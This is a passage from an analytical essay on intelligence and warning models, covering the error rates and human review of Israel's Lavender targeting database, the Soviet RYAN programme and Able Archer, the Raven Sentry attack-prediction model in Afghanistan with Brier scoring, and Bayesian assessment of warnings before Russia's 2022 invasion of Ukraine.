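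### The military's denial and the later reporting

The IDF rejected this account in a reply that The Guardian printed in full as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024). The IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives whom the military could attack.

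In June 2024, the IDF published a longer description, *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024), which says that a person's presence in the database cannot be the sole basis for treating him as a target. An analyst must identify the target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike, after weighing the expected harm to civilians from that attack. The IDF argues that tools like Lavender make analysts better informed and less prone to error.

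The denial that the IDF uses AI to identify operatives is hard to reconcile with a 2023 talk by one of its officers. Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* quotes Colonel Yoav, who ran the AI centre of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit. He described a system that locates "dangerous people" from a list of people the military had already incriminated. He may have meant a system other than Lavender, but the denial covered any AI system used to identify operatives.

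A Washington Post investigation from December 2024, republished by the NZ Herald, supports parts of both accounts. Three people familiar with Lavender confirmed that it scored people on their likelihood of belonging to a militant group. The rules had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a prediction, and two people said the military cut this to one when the war began. A soldier said that poorly trained colleagues in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any corroboration, and another source said that at certain times it was enough to check that the target was male. But analysts vetting the tools' recommendations took between three minutes and five hours, so B.'s 20 seconds was not the general practice. The Post's account does not include the 37,000 or 90% figures.

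The New York Times' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (2024) concluded that Israel had adopted flawed methods of finding targets. It also supports the officers' account of the limit on civilian deaths. GMA Network's *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza assault*, which summarises the newspaper's interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, reports that mid-ranking officers could order strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk, including strikes on ordinary fighters at home.

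No outsider has been able to inspect Lavender. Fortune (2024) could not verify what +972's sources said, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* and Sylvia (2025) both note that the claims can't be fully checked unless the IDF opens its systems. Part of the disagreement may also arise because the IDF describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what people did. Records could settle much of it, especially a count of the names analysts rejected. For example, if one name in ten was wrong and analysts rejected one in a thousand, they caught at most 1% of the errors.

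### What several hundred names can establish

Assume for now that the officers described the sample check correctly. It was a reasonable idea. Checkers who draw names at random and can find out the truth about each one don't need to understand a model to measure how often it is wrong. If they check *n* names and a share *p* turns out to be wrong, the 95% interval for the error rate on the whole list is roughly

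$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The officers gave no exact sample size. If they checked 300 names and found 30 errors, the interval for the error rate runs from about 7% to 13%. On a list of 37,000, that would mean between 2,600 and 4,800 people wrongly marked, with 3,700 as the best single estimate. Checking 900 names would narrow the range only to 8% to 12%, so the sample's size was not its main weakness.

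A bigger problem is how the checkers knew the right answer. If they consulted the same phone records as the model, they would tend to repeat its mistakes. A man who had bought a militant's old phone would look like a militant to both. If the checkers recognised only two out of three wrong names, a measured error rate of 10% would mean a true rate of 15%. A larger sample would make the measured rate more precise but would not correct this error.

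The checkers also seem to have measured affiliation with Hamas, when they should have measured membership in its military wing. +972 Magazine reports 90% accuracy on "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere treats the other 10% as people outside the military wing. Hamas ran Gaza's government, so a police clerk could be affiliated with it and have no part in the fighting. If the checkers counted such people as correct identifications, more than 10% of the people on the list were not members of the military wing.

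An average can also hide a group for which the model does badly. Suppose that 80% of the names on the list carry a 5% error rate and the remaining 20% carry a 30% rate:

$$0.80\times5\%+0.20\times30\%=10\%$$

In a sample of 300, that is 12 errors among 240 names and 18 among the other 60. Checkers who noted which group each name belonged to would easily notice the difference, but those who only counted errors would report just the overall rate of 10%. The group with the higher error rate could be civil defence workers, or people who shared a militant's name and nickname. The officers said Lavender had marked both kinds of people by mistake.

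Small groups need samples of their own. If civil defence workers make up 2% of the list, a sample of 300 will contain about six of them. Even if the checkers find no errors among those six, the error rate for all civil defence workers on the list could be nearly 40%. Choosing the groups requires someone who knows Gaza well enough to guess where a model of phone habits would fail.

B. defended the statistical approach, telling +972 Magazine that he trusted it more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". This is a serious argument, because human analysts make mistakes too, and nobody has published their error rate for comparison. But the number of people on the list also matters. In earlier wars it held a few dozen senior operatives. If analysts had been wrong about 15% of 50 names, they would have endangered seven or eight wrongly identified people and their families, whereas a model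 that is wrong about 10% of 37,000 names endangers 3,700 such people and their families.

Even a perfect list would not show that a strike was justified. One officer, A., gave the example of a house with one militant and ten civilians. If 100 strikes on such houses kill everyone inside, and 10% of the names are wrong, they kill 90 militants and 1,010 civilians. With no wrong names, they kill 100 militants and 1,000 civilians. Nearly all the civilian deaths come from the decision to bomb people at home and from the limit on how many others may die with them. Sir David Omand, a former head of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, similarly said in The National's *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024) that if things were going wrong, it was because people had set the wrong rules, not because the machines were malfunctioning.

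### Lowering the bar after the check

A sample describes only the list it came from, so its results may not hold for a list made with a lower threshold. B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors shouted at his unit for more.

Suppose 10,000 people score above 80, and a sound sample shows that 10% of them are wrongly marked. An officer then lowers the threshold to 70, which adds another 10,000 people. They resemble known militants less closely, so the model will probably be wrong about more of them, say 40%. The list now contains 1,000 + 4,000 wrong names out of 20,000, or 25%. The old sample can't show this increase because it includes nobody who scored between 70 and 80, so officers may keep quoting 10%. Even 25% understates the error rate relevant to the officer's decision, which is the 40% among the people added.

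Raising the score threshold weakens the evidence from a sample check much less than lowering it does. If the checkers kept each person's score, they can drop the sampled people who fall below the new threshold and recalculate the accuracy from those who remain. If the threshold is lowered, they have to draw a new sample from the people just added.

A wider definition of "militant" can make the error rate look better without changing who is on the list. Suppose that 30 of 300 sampled names are wrong and 20 of those belong to police officers. If the military counts police officers as Hamas operatives, only ten errors remain, and the model's measured accuracy rises from 90% to about 97%. B. said that broader definitions did at times bring in police and civil defence staff. Another source, who had worked with the data team, said that the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security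 Ministry. If so, the model had learned to flag similar people, whatever definition the officers applied afterwards.

Even with a fixed score threshold and a fixed definition, the sample would not have stayed valid for long. The Post's sources said that frequent changes of address and phone number could raise a person's score. In peacetime, such changes might be a useful sign that someone is in hiding. Once bombing had driven most of Gaza's people from their homes, civilians were changing address too, so moving often did little to distinguish militants from civilians.

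### What a record of contacts leaves out

Communications data can show that two phones were in contact, when, and roughly where, but not why. A Hamas commander's phone may be in regular contact with his deputy, his brother, a doctor and a man who keeps refusing his attempts to recruit him. A model that compares patterns of contact will rate some of these people as similar, and the man who refuses may call more often than the deputy. The model can measure how closely the man who refuses resembles known militants, but the data doesn't contain his role in the organisation or his intentions.

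B. said that Israel wanted the system because it had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. The list of known militants used for training therefore probably leaned towards people important or careless enough for Israeli intelligence to have found them already. Their phone use may be a poor guide to a junior fighter's.

Checking that a target is male does little to catch these errors. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, all of whom would pass the check. If the check passes every real militant and 80% of the people wrongly marked, its likelihood ratio is 1/0.80 = 1.25. It would then raise the odds that a name is right from 9 to 1 to 11.25 to 1, or from a probability of 90% to about 92%.

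A reviewer needs to know who has the phone now to recognize that the target is the brother, and could check by comparing the voice with an earlier recording of the militant. The file should give the date when someone last tied the number to the militant. Recognizing the police clerk requires evidence of what he does, such as a captured membership roll that names his unit, and it must be recent enough to show that he hasn't left. The features that raised the score would also help, because a reviewer who sees "shares a group chat with a known militant" can ask whether it is a family chat. At least one item should come from outside the phone data, as the old rule of two human-derived sources required.

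Reviewers also need time to read all this and some reason to expect that the machine may be wrong, because automation bias inclines people to accept its answer without weighing the contrary evidence. At five hours per name, the roughly 300 soldiers whom the Post describes would have needed about seven weeks of 12-hour days to review 37,000 names. That is slow for a war, but the pace was a choice, and the IDF could have shortened the list instead.

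The commander who approves a strike needs to know which parts of the file came from the score. Former officials told the Post that senior commanders did not learn whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources, and one doubted that the report writers always knew. A commander who does not know this could mistake Lavender's rating and an analyst's summary of that rating for two independent sources that agree.

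## Two warning models: the Soviet RYAN programme and Raven Sentry in Afghanistan

A warning model estimates what an adversary will do next, whereas Lavender rated people on what they already were. It usually does this by combining many signs that would mean little individually. The Soviet Union's RYAN programme looked for preparations for an American nuclear attack. No attack ever came, so its users had almost no outcomes to check it against. Raven Sentry, an American model, predicted insurgent attacks in Afghanistan, which were frequent enough for its users to count its mistakes.

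### A score for national power

RYAN is an abbreviation of the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", and some documents call it VRYAN, with a V for "surprise". The name covered both a computer model that compared Soviet and American power and a worldwide watch for signs that an attack was coming.

Most public knowledge of the computer model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a declassified report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board in the United States. According to the report, the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, developed the model in the 1970s. About 200 employees kept its 40,000 weighted elements up to date. These reportedly reflected the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. The model set the combined power of the United States at 100 and scored Soviet power against it. Soviet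 experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60, preferred 70, and regarded 40 as critical. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45.

A weighted score depends heavily on who picks the weights. Nobody outside has seen RYAN's, but an invented example with three elements shows the effect. Suppose the USSR has 100% of American missile strength, 50% of its industrial output and 20% of its computing power. With weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the score is

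$$0.2\times100+0.4\times50+0.4\times20=48$$

With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the result is 69. The first result is alarmingly close to 40 and the second is almost at the preferred level, even though the missiles and factories are the same. In a model with 40,000 elements, the judgement behind the weights is divided among so many elements that nobody can find it by reading the monthly total.

The inputs could also be wrong. Warsaw Pact sources said the Pershing II missile, which NATO was about to deploy in West Germany, had a range of 2,500 km, enough to reach Moscow. The Advisory Board gives its range as 1,800 km, which was too short to reach the city.

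Even a perfectly accurate score would have measured only capability. The KGB's analysts inferred intention from capability by assuming that the United States might be inclined to attack once it had decisive superiority. Yuri Andropov, the KGB's chief and later the Soviet leader, had doubts about this. In 1981 he told the head of East German state security that the Americans were preparing for war but weren't willing to start one, and that they wanted enough superiority to declare checkmate without fighting. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) quotes the conversation from East German files. If Andropov was right, a falling score was a reason to expect American pressure rather than an attack, but the model couldn't distinguish between the two.

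The score's influence on Soviet leaders is uncertain. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board suspected that the score appealed to them because almost all had trained as engineers. A partly blacked-out passage of its report appears to say that the USSR would launch a pre-emptive attack within weeks of the score falling below 40. But the board found no evidence that the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, had ever made contingency plans based on the model.

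### Full car parks and blood donors

The other half of RYAN relied on people. In February 1983, KGB headquarters sent its stations in NATO countries a permanent order to look for preparations for a nuclear attack. Headquarters estimated that only seven to ten days would pass between NATO's preliminary decision and the strike. Stations had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing.

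The signs on the watch list ranged from the obvious to the peculiar. Miles lists intensified maintenance of nuclear missiles, protective suits for troops, unusually full car parks at government buildings, officials leaving a dinner abruptly, blood drives, transfers of wealth to Swiss banks and the mass slaughter of livestock. The Wilson Center Digital Archive holds a translation of the November 1984 version of the KGB's catalogue. Soviet-bloc services kept arguing over what belonged in it and did not settle on 292 indicators until 1986.

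A long list of warning signs will produce some alarms by coincidence. If each of the 292 signs appeared by chance in one fortnight out of twenty, the stations would see about 15 of them every fortnight even in complete peace. To judge whether 15 is worrying, an analyst also needs reports that the other 277 were absent. The stations had orders to report even when they had nothing new, which could have supplied this information. But the London station often failed to send its fortnightly reports, and headquarters rewarded it for finding signs.

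The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board describes what happened in London, drawing partly on Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who was secretly working for the British. In March 1984 the head of the station had an officer forward a report of a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an American base in England. The station had taken the story from a British newspaper, but it reached Moscow as a top-priority cable marked strategically important. A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to the BBC. Somebody also reported a local campaign for blood donors, which matched an item on the list, and headquarters singled out that report as especially interesting.

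Most of the KGB officers in London doubted that an attack was coming, but they sent the reports anyway because Moscow had asked for them. KGB practice was to leave out the specific source, so a reader at headquarters couldn't tell a newspaper story from an agent's report, or see that the officer who had sent it didn't believe it. The board called the result "a self-reinforcing cycle", in which the leaders' fear led to more reports and those reports made them more afraid.

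Reports from allied services did little to break the cycle. According to a CIA monograph (1997), the KGB abandoned its usual caution in collecting warning signs and relied heavily on East German intelligence. But Moscow had given the East Germans and Czechoslovaks the same assignment. If a Czechoslovak report agreed with a Soviet one, that could easily be because two people had looked for the same sign, so the agreement wouldn't count as corroboration.

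Some of the KGB's own experts saw parts of the problem. A note by the Stasi (1984), East Germany's security service, records that Major General Shapkin of the KGB warned his hosts at talks in Berlin that August against being deceived by the large number of NATO activities and the indicators that hinted at them. He wanted to keep only the signs of preparations that a surprise attack would require. Stations would now receive tasks based on the list of indicators instead of the list itself, partly to avoid boilerplate replies.

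Indispensable signs are useful mainly when they are absent. If a sign appears before 95% of attacks and in 50% of ordinary fortnights, seeing it multiplies the odds of an attack by only 1.9 (0.95/0.50), while failing to see it cuts the odds to a tenth (0.05/0.50). Shapkin also pointed out that such signs are scarce because about a third of NATO's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so an attacker could skip many of the preparations on the list.

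### Five missiles on a screen

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, decided that the alarm was false. According to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, an alert had already gone automatically to the general staff, and he took less than five minutes to decide, largely on a guess. He described "a funny feeling in my gut" to a reporter.

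He later gave better reasons. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, the main one was that the United States would have opened a nuclear war with a barrage that could cripple the USSR, which five missiles could not do. He also distrusted the satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing.

The first reason depended on knowledge the system didn't have. It was built to detect launches, and five launches counted as more alarming than one. Petrov saw little for an American president to gain from firing five missiles and then waiting for thousands to come back, so to him the small number was evidence against an attack.

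The radars can't have helped Petrov much in the first minutes. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, satellites could give about 30 minutes' warning of American land-based missiles and the older radars about 13. The radars would therefore have detected a real missile roughly 17 minutes after launch. At five minutes, Petrov would have seen an empty radar screen whether or not an attack was under way, so its likelihood ratio was about 1. An empty screen became strong evidence against an attack only later, after he had reported a false alarm.

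Petrov was right, but one correct decision doesn't show that his reasoning was reliable. The same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack that began with a few missiles aimed at Soviet command posts, a scenario Soviet planners feared.

### How close Able Archer came to war

NATO held its yearly Able Archer exercise six weeks later, from 7 to 11 November. Headquarters staff rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The 1983 version used new procedures and included messages that moved imaginary forces from normal readiness up to a general alert. (Historians dispute even the dates. A letter reprinted in Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 less frightening than many have claimed* (2017) corrects another writer who had the exercise starting on 2 November.)

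The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board argued that the Soviet reaction went well beyond the usual. Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions. Air units suspended nearly all other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep aircraft free for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would deliver them. Moscow also cabled its stations in Western Europe on 8 or 9 November to ask about an alert at American bases. The board concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put relations with the USSR "on a hair trigger". It had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried, but found it hard to gauge how worried they were. American intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war.

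The National Security Archive (2015), a research group in Washington, got the report released after a 12-year fight and announced that the war scare had been real. A later posting by the group, reproduced by History News Network, presents documents from the Soviet side that support Gordievsky's description of RYAN. According to the posting, they also show that worries about war reached the Politburo and the general staff that autumn.

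Miles thinks the near miss is a myth. He traces most of the evidence to Gordievsky, whose cable about the American alert has not turned up in any archive. He thinks RYAN could not have warned of an attack because it was still a research project. A month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the Stasi that the "central and fundamental decisions" about RYAN were still to come. East Germany's best-placed spy at NATO headquarters reported no sign of preparations for war, and Soviet officers who listened to NATO's nuclear communications believed they would recognise a real release order.

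He also looks at what the leaders did. The Politburo had held an emergency meeting in September, the day after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. At its first meeting after Able Archer it discussed only domestic business. The general staff had accepted Petrov's verdict at once. And Miles says that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the very day the exercise moved on to nuclear weapons, when officers who feared a disguised attack should have been most alert. (The Advisory Board has the alert ending by 11 November, which would make this point much weaker.)

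Miles's research-project argument is weaker than he suggests. The Stasi note supports him on the computers, since it shows that in August 1984 the KGB was still planning how to evaluate incoming signs by computer and had set up a division to run the programme only a month before. But stations had been under orders to look for signs of attack since February 1983, and a cable from a frightened officer can alarm its readers without any computer. The Advisory Board also described the power score as a working product that went to the Politburo every month. Its sources for this are blacked out, so outsiders can't weigh them against the East German files.

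Witnesses on both sides had reasons to slant their accounts. Gordievsky gained standing in the West from his story, as a Soviet marshal bitterly pointed out, and retired Soviet commanders were reluctant to admit that they had nearly panicked over an exercise. There is fairly good evidence that some Soviet leaders feared an American first strike in these years and that parts of their forces took precautions in November, but only thin evidence that anyone with authority came close to ordering a nuclear attack.

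American analysts had the reverse problem of deciding what Soviet alarm meant. In May 1984 they stated without qualification that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board objected most to the lack of qualification. It wanted analysts to set out three explanations (propaganda, a power struggle in the Kremlin, and real fear) and to weight each by its probability and by the harm that would follow from wrongly rejecting it. For example, propaganda might have a probability of 60% and real fear 15%, but wrongly dismissing the fear might be fifty times as harmful as wrongly dismissing propaganda. The weighted risk of dismissing the fear would then be 0.15 × 50 = 7.5, against 0.6 for propaganda. An estimate that reported only the most likely explanation would omit real fear, the explanation that most needed a plan.

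### Predicting attacks on Afghan towns

By 2019, American troops were leaving Afghanistan, and their intelligence staff were losing the patrols and local contacts that had warned them of attacks. To compensate, a small group of intelligence officers worked with engineers from a private company on a model that would predict insurgent attacks on district and provincial centres. Thomas Spahr (2024), a US Army colonel, describes the project in *Raven Sentry*, an article in the Army War College's journal *Parameters*.

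Raven Sentry's inputs were mostly unclassified. They included records of past attacks, the weather, the calendar, news and social media, and commercial satellite images that could show unusual activity around mosques, religious schools and places where insurgents had gathered before. Attacks were more likely when the temperature was above 4°C, the moon was less than 30% lit and it wasn't raining. Some attacks took place in the same spots and at the same time of year as attacks on Soviet forces in the 1980s.

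An analyst can see why a dark, dry night suits an ambush, so signs like this are easier to judge than the features inside an image detector, even if the analyst can't reconstruct how the model combined them with everything else. Spahr largely credits the model's adoption to commanders who tolerated early failures, which gave analysts and engineers time to correct it together. Analysts used its warnings as cues. When the model flagged a town, they could direct other sensors there and check, so a false alarm wasted some hours of surveillance.

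By October 2020, according to Spahr, the model was about 70% accurate, roughly as good as human analysts and much faster. The figure seems to be the share of its most confident warnings (those that put the chance of an attack at 80 to 90%) that were followed by an attack. If so, the model was somewhat overconfident, and the figure doesn't show how many attacks came without a warning.

Raven Sentry ended in August 2021, when the coalition withdrew and the Taliban took Kabul. Many district centres surrendered that summer with little or no fighting, and a model trained on attacks had few examples of such surrenders to learn from.

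### Scoring a warning

A single accuracy figure throws away most of what a probability forecast contains. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts, keeps it. For each place, take the forecast probability *f* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if an attack happened and 0 if it didn't. Square the gap between them, then average over all *N* forecasts:

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-o_i)^2$$

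A lower score is better, and zero is perfect. Squaring the error penalises confident mistakes heavily. A forecast of 0.9 for a town that nobody attacks scores 0.81, while a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whether or not an attack happens.

Suppose a model covers ten districts for a week. It gives four of them a 0.7 chance of attack, and insurgents attack three. It gives the other six a 0.1 chance, and insurgents attack one. The squared errors for the four high forecasts add up to 3 × 0.09 + 1 × 0.49 = 0.76. Those for the six low forecasts add up to 5 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.86. The total is 1.62, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.162.

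That score means little without a baseline. Insurgents attacked four of the ten districts, so a forecaster who knew only the overall rate would have given every district a probability of 0.4. That forecaster would have scored (4 × 0.36 + 6 × 0.16)/10 = 0.24. The model's error is about a third lower.

The score can also be split into parts to show where the improvement came from. The model was well calibrated, since the attack rate was 0.75 where it forecast 0.7 and about 0.17 where it forecast 0.1. These small mismatches added only 0.004 to its score. Separating dangerous districts from safer ones lowered the score by 0.082, so the total is 0.24 + 0.004 − 0.082 = 0.162. The lazy forecaster is perfectly calibrated but gives every district the same number, so it does not separate them at all. A commander who has troops for four districts out of ten needs that separation to decide where to send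 them.

Ten forecasts are far too few to judge the model. If insurgents had spared the one low-risk district they attacked, its score would have dropped from 0.162 to 0.082. But Afghanistan had hundreds of districts, so a model that scored them every week would produce thousands of forecasts a year. These wouldn't be fully independent, because one offensive can hit several neighbouring districts, but they would still be enough to show within months whether a model beats the lazy forecast and whether it has started to get worse.

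### An event that never happens

Nobody can do this for a nuclear first strike. If one Cold War forecaster had put the chance of an American attack at 0.1% a year and another at 2%, their Brier scores after 40 years without an attack would be 0.000001 and 0.0004. Both scores are nearly perfect, and a forecaster who said zero every year would have a perfect one. Yet the forecaster who said 2% believed that an attack within those 40 years was more likely than not, while the one who said 0.1% put the chance at about 4%.

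Bayes's rule doesn't separate them much better. The probability of 40 years without an attack is about 0.96 if the first is right and 0.45 if the second is, a likelihood ratio of only 2.2. At the usual 95% level, that record is compatible even with a yearly chance of an attack as high as 7%.

Users of a model like RYAN can still test parts of it. They can check whether satellites detect ordinary test launches, and they can measure how often each sign appears in peacetime. A few months of counting would have shown the KGB how common blood drives were in London. These counts give one half of a likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing the sign when no attack is coming. The other half, the probability of seeing it when an attack is coming, has to come from theory, wargames or history. Soviet planners relied on history. The CIA monograph traces RYAN partly to memories of Hitler's surprise invasion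 in 1941, a single case from before the nuclear age. Users can sometimes trust a model for its track record without knowing its reasons, but a model of a first strike has no track record, so they can judge it only by its reasons.

### When a warning spoils its own score

Forecasts of frequent events can be hard to score too, because people act on them. Suppose the commander in the ten-district example reinforces the four districts with forecasts of 0.7, and the insurgents see the extra troops and call off two of their three attacks there. The high forecasts now add 1 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49 = 1.56 to the total squared error, and the model's score worsens from 0.162 to 0.242. The score for forecasting 0.4 everywhere improves to 0.20, because there are fewer attacks. The model now scores worse than that uniform forecast, even though its warnings prevented two attacks.

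An evaluator who doesn't know about the reinforcements may scrap a good model. An evaluator may also keep a bad one if its defenders claim that every false alarm was an attack deterred. Good records can reduce both risks. If staff write down what the commander did after each warning, an evaluator can score the model on the warned districts that got no reinforcements because none were available. The comparison is fair only if those districts were otherwise similar to the reinforced ones. Sending troops to a random half of the warned districts would make it fair, but few commanders would leave a town exposed to evaluate a model. Evaluators can also look for evidence that an attack had been planned, such as an abandoned weapons cache or a prisoner who knew the plan.

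Moscow had even less evidence to go on after Able Archer. The absence of an attack was consistent both with NATO never having planned one and with Soviet readiness having deterred it. As the exercise ended, Defence Minister Dmitry Ustinov told his officers that no enemy intrigues would catch them unawares. In the worst case, Soviet leaders would have responded to a RYAN warning by striking first. The United States would then have retaliated, and survivors could not have told from the arrival of American missiles whether the warning had been true.

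## Seen preparations and disputed intentions in Ukraine in 2022 and Israel in 2023

The KGB's stations collected signs of an attack that never came, but Russia did invade Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and Hamas did attack Israel on 7 October 2023. In both cases, intelligence services had seen much of the preparation but disagreed or were mistaken about what it meant. In published accounts, AI played little part in either outcome, so the disagreements and mistakes can't be attributed to an opaque model.

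### The build-up everyone could see

Russia did little to hide its military buildup near Ukraine. In April 2021 it massed troops there, as many as 80,000 by Ukrainian estimates, for what it called a surprise check, and then announced that they were going home. That autumn, after a large exercise called Zapad-2021, British officials noticed that some prominent units had stayed in Belarus with stocks of ammunition. By December, the Washington Post had seen briefings in which American officials counted 70,000 troops near the border and expected up to 175,000. Estonia's foreign intelligence service later put the total above 150,000 and wrote that once the troops were ready, "only a political decision is required".

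Outsiders could check much of this. Maxar, an American satellite company, released images of the build-up, and people posted sightings on social media. DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022), from a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, had listed shipments of blood and food by 1 February. According to Euronews (2022), the American and British governments also published maps of the expected invasion routes and possible dates.

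Isachenkov (2022), in *Russia moves more troops westward amid Ukraine tensions*, reported for the Associated Press that Moscow was sending soldiers from its far east to Belarus for joint drills, which offered an innocent explanation for the movement.

Software may have helped people sort the images, but officials credited the warning to satellites, intercepts and human sources. Manson reported that Maven's detectors weren't suited to snow or tanks in February 2022.

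### Agreement about the tanks, disagreement about the war

Hardly anyone in the Western services disputed the detections. The general who took over French military intelligence after the invasion said the agency had a "clear and comprehensive" picture of the build-up.

The Americans and British also had evidence about Russia's plans. US officials said they had penetrated the Russian political and military leadership, and in October 2021 they told the White House that the Russians thought they could take Kyiv in 72 hours. Former intelligence officials told The Intercept (2022) that they doubted anyone was reading President Vladimir Putin's own communications. They thought the Americans had more likely intercepted people below him, because ordering so large an operation meant telling officials who then had to tell others.

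American officials acknowledged that a plan to invade did not mean Putin had decided to carry it out. In December 2021 the White House national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said Putin "had not yet made a decision". Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, said much the same in late January. But shortly before the invasion Kahl reportedly told the CIA's director that it "was not going to happen", and he was in Ukraine for talks when it began.

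French analysts thought that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. They expected Russia to wait for better weather if it attacked at all, and intelligence from allies changed their minds only the evening before the invasion. President Volodymyr Zelensky's circle also thought an invasion would be irrational. Zelensky had another reason to say so in public, because talk of war was causing panic in the markets and he feared that people would flee. His commanders expected the main attack in the eastern Donbas region and thought the troops north of Kyiv were a diversion. When the invasion began, Russian forces north of Kyiv outnumbered the Ukrainians there by 12 to 1.

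The French were right that Russia would suffer heavy losses. By August 2023, American officials privately put Russian casualties at about 300,000, including 120,000 dead. But a leader weighs the losses he expects, and Putin seems to have expected a short war. Russian troops packed dress uniforms for a victory parade and had supplies for about four days. Analysts call the French mistake mirror imaging, which means assuming that an adversary would weigh a decision as the analyst would.

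American analysts correctly predicted the invasion but overestimated the Russian army. They thought Kyiv could fall quickly, and one estimate put Russian deaths at only 3,000 to 10,000. Berrier, of the Defense Intelligence Agency, later admitted that he had questioned Ukraine's will to fight and called this "a bad assessment". Analysts can count tanks in satellite images, but the images don't show whether the crews trust their officers or have working radios.

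Overrating the Russian army may even have helped the Americans forecast the invasion. Putin overrated it in much the same way, and an analyst who had foreseen how badly it would fight would have had one more reason to doubt that he would invade.

### Blood, a withdrawal and an order

More pictures of tanks couldn't settle this argument. It required an indicator whose probability differed sharply between the rival explanations.

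VOA's *Officials Say Russia Moved Blood Supplies Near Ukraine, Adding to US Concern* carries a January 2022 Reuters report in which three unnamed American officials said Russia had moved blood towards the border. Blood keeps for only weeks, so an army has little reason to move much of it for an exercise, and the move seemed to be a sign that Russia intended to attack. Ben Hodges, a retired American general, said the supplies didn't guarantee an attack, but that "you would not execute another attack unless you have that in hand".

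The tank-park example left the probability of invasion at about 21%, or odds of 0.264. Suppose that an analyst would detect blood supplies before 60% of invasions and during 5% of exercises. These figures are illustrative, like the earlier ones. Then

$$0.264\times\frac{0.60}{0.05}\approx3.17$$

which is a probability of about 76%. A failure to detect any blood would have lowered it to about 10%, since the likelihood ratio would be 0.40/0.95.

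The 76% applies only if the report was true. A day after the report, CNN's *US officials*, by Bertrand, Liebermann and Chance, quoted two senior defence officials who made the same claim. But all five officials worked for one government and may have read the same document, so the CNN story was weak corroboration. According to Euromaidan Press' *Reports about Russian blood supplies on Ukraine border may be psyops*, Ukraine's defence ministry objected that the claim was unconfirmed and might be part of Russia's psychological warfare.

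Suppose such a report would appear 10% of the time even if no blood had moved. The probability of seeing the report is then 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.64 before an invasion and 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.145 during an exercise. The likelihood ratio therefore drops from 12 to 4.4, which lowers the probability of invasion from 76% to 54%.

The calculation also leaves out the possibility of a bluff. Go back to the case where the report is certainly true, and suppose that before any evidence arrives the probabilities are 20% for invasion, 30% for a bluff and 50% for an exercise. Suppose too that a bluffer masses tanks as reliably as an invader and that an analyst would detect blood supplies during 30% of bluffs. Multiplying the starting probability by those of the tanks and the blood gives

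- invasion: 0.20 × 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.114
- bluff: 0.30 × 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.086
- exercise: 0.50 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.023

Dividing each by their sum gives 51% for invasion, 39% for a bluff and 10% for an exercise. The blood supplies are evidence mainly against an exercise.

On 15 February, Russia announced that some of its troops were returning to base. Pictures of tanks became useful again because they could test this claim. Jim Hockenhull, Britain's chief of defence intelligence, said his staff had seen no evidence of a withdrawal and that Russia was still adding forces. The false announcement was strong evidence against an exercise, because troops who have finished an exercise go home. It was weaker evidence against a bluff, because a government that wants to frighten its neighbour has less reason to pretend that its troops are leaving, though it may do so to keep everyone guessing.

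The best evidence against a bluff came last. RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* reports that American intelligence agencies said they knew Russian commanders had received orders to proceed, and that President Joe Biden said he was "convinced" Putin had decided on war. Suppose analysts would obtain such a report before 40% of invasions, during 4% of bluffs and during 1% of exercises. Combined with the evidence from the tanks and blood supplies, it raises the probability of invasion from 51% to about 93%. Even this evidence could mislead, since a bluffer who knows his communications are being intercepted can issue orders for his opponents to overhear.

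The Americans still got the date wrong, first suggesting 20 January and then 16 February. Grabo notes that troops already in position need their final orders only a few hours before an attack, so a leader can change the date after analysts have reported it.

### Heuer's table of rival explanations

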